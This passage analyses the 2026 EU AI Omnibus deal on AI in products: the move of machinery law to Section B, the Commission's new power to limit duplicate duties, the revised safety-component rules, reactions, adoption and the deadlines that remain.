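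Parliament gave up more. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, Kokalari said that Parliament had wanted to transfer twelve laws but that "the Council has only accepted the machinery regulation". Kokalari called it "a major battle" and said the concession was not only for Germany, because many European companies had complained about the rules for machines. The same article describes the machinery transfer as a key German demand, and both can be true. Germany did not get everything either. Richter had spoken of industrial regulation in general, which could have included the laws on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

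Parliament did better on some of the other open topics:

- Providers of generative AI already on sale had to mark its output by 2 December 2026, a date much closer to Parliament's than to the Council's.
- Member states must open their regulatory sandboxes by 2 August 2027, four months earlier than the Council had wanted.
- National authorities can ask the AI Office to act against a system under its supervision, and it must answer within four months. Parliament had wanted them to be able to step in themselves.

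The Council may have conceded these points in return for keeping eleven laws in Section A, though the negotiators may equally have settled each topic separately.

### What happened to machinery

The European Union's regulation deletes the first entry in Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. In recital 42, the legislators say that applying both laws to machines "might lead to overlaps". They also refer to "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", but don't explain what distinguishes a machine from a lift or a pressure vessel.

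They could have given a better reason. TÜV AI.Lab had found AI-specific requirements in only one of the twelve product laws, the one on machinery. The EU had rewritten that law in 2023 with software and autonomous systems in mind. The machinery law was therefore probably the easiest to justify moving, as well as the one that Germany and its manufacturers cared about most.

The high-risk classification rule in Article 6(1) still applies to machines, and only the duties that follow from it have changed. The provider of a robot's camera system, for example, will find its AI requirements in machinery law. The Commission must add those requirements by delegated act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Table.Media's first report wrongly stated that AI covered by the Machinery Regulation would no longer automatically count as high-risk.

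Parliament's amendment 75 would have applied AI requirements through machinery law straight away, whereas the final text applies none until the Commission acts. But the Commission must then ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. This sets a minimum, while amendment 75 had set only a maximum. The Commission must also carry over a longer list of duties, which now includes quality management, log-keeping, post-sale monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

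Opponents of the transfer had complained that most of these duties would disappear. On paper, the agreement protects workers better than Parliament's amendment would have, but the protection now depends on the Commission doing its work properly and on time.

The agreement gives machine makers a single law to follow but may not reduce their duties. VDMA, the German machinery association, got the transfer it had asked for, with conditions that could bring back most of the AI Act's duties on manufacturers.

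The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so these companies must adapt to it first and may have to revise the same files again when the AI requirements arrive. Since Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to object, an act adopted after early April 2028 might miss the deadline. Even an act adopted in March would leave manufacturers far less than the year that companies say they need to implement a single standard.

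### Relief for the eleven laws that stayed

Makers of toys, lifts, medical devices and the other Section A products will have to meet the AI Act's duties directly from 2 August 2028. In return, the legislators adopted most of the package Cyprus had prepared in April and strengthened parts of it.

The main example is the new Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where a product law protects people at least as well. The final version differs from the April draft in several ways:

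- It covers Articles 17 to 25 as well as Articles 9 to 15, so the Commission can also limit duties on quality management and the duties of importers and distributors.
- The Commission must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027. The draft had set no deadline.
- The Commission will use delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either extends the period.

The last change matters most to Parliament, which could not have blocked the implementing acts in the April draft. Agence Europe, citing the Council's press release of 7 May, still reported that the Commission would use implementing acts, but the compromise text that the Council circulated later that month provides for delegated acts.

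The company whose software checks photographs of moles for skin cancer, for example, must already run a quality management system under medical device law, so the Commission could release it from the parts of Article 17 that this system covers. The Commission is less likely to release it from the logging requirements, because medical device law has no close equivalent. The company must still follow the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale and reporting incidents, because the Commission's new power does not cover Articles 72 and 73.

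The Commission may find little to limit. TÜV AI.Lab had found AI-specific requirements in only one law, and the new power does not cover that law now that it has moved out of Section A.

Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the European consumer organisation BEUC saw the power as a back door for future deregulation, because the Commission could use it without a new law. BEUC is right that Parliament and the Council will not vote on each limit in the usual way. But Article 2(13) does not let the Commission take a whole product out of the AI Act, and a court could annul a limit that lowered protection, because it would break the article's conditions.

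#### The safety component

The legislators adopted the presidency's definition of a safety function and added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience, automation or quality control is not a safety component.
- Such AI is a safety component after all if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- A product does not meet the third-party condition if it needs outside assessment only because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals.

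The first two paragraphs together are close to Parliament's amendment 35, including the condition about dangerous failures that option C had appeared to drop. The agreement left out Parliament's narrower test in amendment 34, so AI that tunes combustion in a gas boiler remains high-risk even if the boiler has a separate safety cut-off.

The third paragraph, which resembles part of option C, should remove the doubt about Wi-Fi routers whose AI only picks the clearest channel. The second paragraph may also narrow the definition slightly, because it mentions only health and safety, while the general definition also covers failures that endanger property. If a failure of a boiler's energy-saving software could at worst flood an empty cellar, the maker can now argue that the software is not a safety component. An authority might reply that preventing a flood is a safety matter, so guidance needs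 to clarify the point.

Most systems that can injure someone will keep their existing classification. The change still helps companies whose AI is harmless, because they no longer have to infer from a general definition that a convenience feature is not high-risk.

#### Assessment, paperwork and standards

The new Article 43(3) includes the presidency's clarification that a manufacturer does not have to use a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI. Whether a manufacturer can avoid using one still depends on the delayed standards.

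The agreement also restored the rules on notified bodies that Parliament had deleted. A body that already certifies lifts or medical devices can assess the AI in them before it is designated under the AI Act, if the authorities have checked its competence and independence. It must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, one application will cover both laws, and a body that works under several product laws has to apply only once. This should ease the shortage of assessment bodies, but not the shortage of trained staff.

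Small and medium-sized firms can submit a simplified technical file, which notified bodies must accept. Those without partner or linked companies can also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the original Act gave only to microenterprises. These changes may help a medical technology start-up more than Article 2(13), because they don't require the Commission to prove that two laws give equivalent protection.

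The Commission must also ask the European standards bodies to develop standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. This closely resembles option B. The request covers all of Annex I, including machinery.

The agreement also kept Parliament's clause on the overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act. The legislators acknowledged in a recital that the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule and that they were repeating it to make it more visible. Existing law therefore already addressed part of the companies' complaint about a "triple layer" of regulation.

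The final regulation omits one item from the Cypriot presidency's package, a proposed paragraph under which providers would not need to examine risks "manifestly not posed" by their system's purpose. The presidency's example was a safety component in a machine, so the negotiators may have thought the paragraph unnecessary once machinery had moved.

### What each side gained and gave up

| Question | Parliament in March | Presidency's package in April | Final regulation |
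|---|---|---|---|
| Which laws move to Section B? | All twelve | None, but machinery possible under option D | Machinery |
| How do AI requirements reach a law that moves? | Directly, where "relevant" | Not settled | Through a Commission act that must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Can the Commission limit duplicate duties in Section A? | No Section A left | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, by 2 August 2027 |
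| Can Parliament block those limits? | No Section A left | No | Yes |
| Is combustion AI high-risk if a separate cut-off meets the safety rules? | Possibly not | Yes | Yes |

The Council kept eleven laws under one set of AI rules and prevented a much narrower definition of high-risk AI. In exchange, it gave up its position that all these products should fall under the same rules, which will make it harder to refuse an exemption to the next sector. The legislators justified the exemption by citing overlaps that "might" occur, and makers of lifts or medical devices can make the same argument about their own laws.

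Parliament won the transfer that mattered most to the EPP's industrial supporters, along with deadlines for the Commission and a veto over its acts. Parliament did not get the simpler structure it had promised. A firm that sells person-detection systems to makers of robots, lifts and toys now has to follow machinery law for the robots and the AI Act for the lifts and toys.

The extra weeks of talks also produced the detailed duty to write AI requirements for machinery, which option D had lacked.

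### How people reacted

Kokalari said the deal would "remove overlaps" and that it showed politics could move as quickly as technology, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. McNamara, who had feared that moving AI rules into product laws could amount to deregulation, spoke instead about the ban on nudification tools. Kim van Sparrentak, the Green who had called the April breakdown a coup, also praised the ban, so both could support the package for reasons that had little to do with the machinery rules.

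According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery but called the deal a "missed opportunity" for medical technology. It argued that the small companies and start-ups that dominate the sector would still face overlapping obligations. The complaint has some basis. Medical device law overlaps with the AI Act more than machinery law does, so medical devices would have had the stronger case for exemption if the legislators had ranked the twelve laws by overlap.

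According to Köver, BEUC objected that machines would escape AI oversight even though people could be hurt when they fail. This affects consumers because machinery law also covers products such as lawnmowers. However, BEUC understated the Commission's duty to write replacement rules.

For the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani argued that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, so the decision to move machinery had created an avoidable safety risk. They blamed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They argued more persuasively that the uncertainty also hurts manufacturers, because a company designing a machine for sale in 2029 does not yet know which AI requirements it must meet or how compliance will be checked.

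Raposo's legal assessment that the omnibus mainly bought time is largely true so far for AI in products. The regulation changed the law for machines and settled some doubts about safety components, but it left the Commission to decide which duties overlap, the question over which the April talks had failed.

Reuters reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". That criticism fits the general postponement better than the machinery transfer, which mainly benefits makers of robots, forklifts and machine tools.

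### Adoption and the Commission's protest

The ambassadors approved the agreement on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The rest of the procedure went quickly:

- Parliament approved the text in plenary on 16 June.
- The Council adopted it on 29 June.
- The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July.
- It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

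The Council of the EU adopted the regulation without discussion on 29 June, when employment and social affairs ministers happened to be meeting in Luxembourg. Its *Draft Minutes* (2026) list no country as voting against the regulation or abstaining, although they do list the governments that refused to support two other laws adopted at the same meeting. The seven countries that had opposed Parliament's transfer in the spring therefore appear to have accepted the compromise.

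Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said in the Council's press release on the adoption that the result showed Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed". The whole package did move quickly, taking about eight months from proposal to publication, but negotiators agreed on the product laws only late in the process.

Belgium and Greece supported the regulation but added statements to the minutes. Belgium made its approval conditional on the ban on sexual deepfakes. It regretted the delay in marking AI-generated content and wanted clearer limits on the use of sensitive data to detect bias. Greece expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the same delay, which it had opposed since the Council first discussed its mandate. Neither statement mentions machinery or the other product laws, the subject of the dispute that had stopped the talks in April.

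The Commission complained about the product rules, saying it was "deeply concerned" about two of its new deadlines. The Council of the EU circulated the Commission's statement on 22 June in *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

It first objected to the deadline of 2 August 2027 for adopting the acts under Article 2(13). In its view, the power is valuable because the Commission can use it whenever new product rules create an overlap, and a deadline could make the power "a one-time exercise". The wording allows that reading, but the legislators gave the Commission the power for five years from July 2026, with automatic extension unless Parliament or the Council objects. A five-year term would make little sense if the power ended after one year, so the better reading is that the deadline applies to the first acts and the Commission can add others later.

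If the power is mainly useful for rules that the EU has yet to adopt, as the objection implies, the Commission probably does not expect to remove many overlapping duties in 2027.

The Commission also objected to the 1 August 2027 deadline for the guidelines on combining AI Act procedures with those of product law. It warned that a deadline a full year before the duties begin could make the guidelines less reliable. But a year is not too early for manufacturers, who need the advice before they design their risk files and quality systems. Legislators also had a reason to insist on a date, because the Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for the high-risk guidelines.

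The Commission did not object to the machinery deadline, although this task may be the hardest of the three. The act for machinery has to turn more than ten articles of the AI Act into requirements for machines, and it must apply on the day the duties begin for everyone else.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026, and the extra time for marking AI-generated content ended the same day. Nearly all the work on AI in products remained to be done. The AI Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* for the European Parliament, updated in October.

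| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation begins to apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining AI Act and product law procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts limiting duplicate duties in Section A |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a template for monitoring after sale |
| 28 January 2028 | Last day for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
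| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for Section A products, and AI requirements for machinery must apply |

The Commission had begun work on the machinery act by August, according to Ståhl and Romani, but it does not appear to have published a draft by early December. It still had about twenty months left, so it was not late. A draft in the first half of 2027 would still give manufacturers a year to prepare and would show whether the Commission intends to carry over the AI Act's duties on data and logging in full or to read "relevant" narrowly.

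The draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk were further along, but the law had changed since they came out. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reported that their first part deals with AI in products, including machines, toys, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The Commission wrote that part for the May consultation, when the original definition of a safety component was still in force. Many of its examples should still apply, because lift doors and gas burners can injure people when their software fails. Its treatment of radio equipment and convenience functions needs checking against the new paragraphs in Article 6. Machine makers also need this guidance, because the coming machinery requirements will apply only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

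#### Medical devices may still move

The largest open question is whether medical devices and in vitro diagnostics will move to Section B, as the Commission proposed in December 2025 as part of its revision of medical device law. The Commission was legally correct that the May agreement does not affect this proposal, since nothing in the AI Omnibus prevents Parliament and the Council from moving more laws later. If they adopted the proposal as it stands, Section A would shrink from eleven laws to nine.

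The Commission also called the agreement "coherent" with its proposal, which overstates how well the two fit. In the AI Omnibus, the legislators left both medical device laws in Section A, named them as examples of laws under which certifiers could use a single application, and gave each a code for the designation of notified bodies. A certifier that works only on medical devices has until January 2028 to apply for a designation that it might not need if the revision passes.

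The skin cancer company also has to prepare for direct AI Act duties that start in August 2028, while the Commission proposes to replace them with duties under medical device law. Its work on training data and bias would probably be useful either way, because official guidance already calls for much of it. But money spent on a contract with a new notified body chosen for its AI designation could be wasted.

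The legislators could use the machinery compromise as a model and move medical devices only on condition that the Commission writes equivalent AI requirements by a fixed date, with the same duties on quality management and incident reporting. Hospitals and doctors who opposed the transfer in April would have more reason to trust this arrangement if the machinery act had already appeared and kept the AI Act's protections.

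The Commission's planned revision of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general template for product laws, could reopen the question of exemptions for other sectors. All eleven laws left in Section A follow the framework, so changes to it could affect how manufacturers of lifts, toys and pressure equipment show that their AI is safe.
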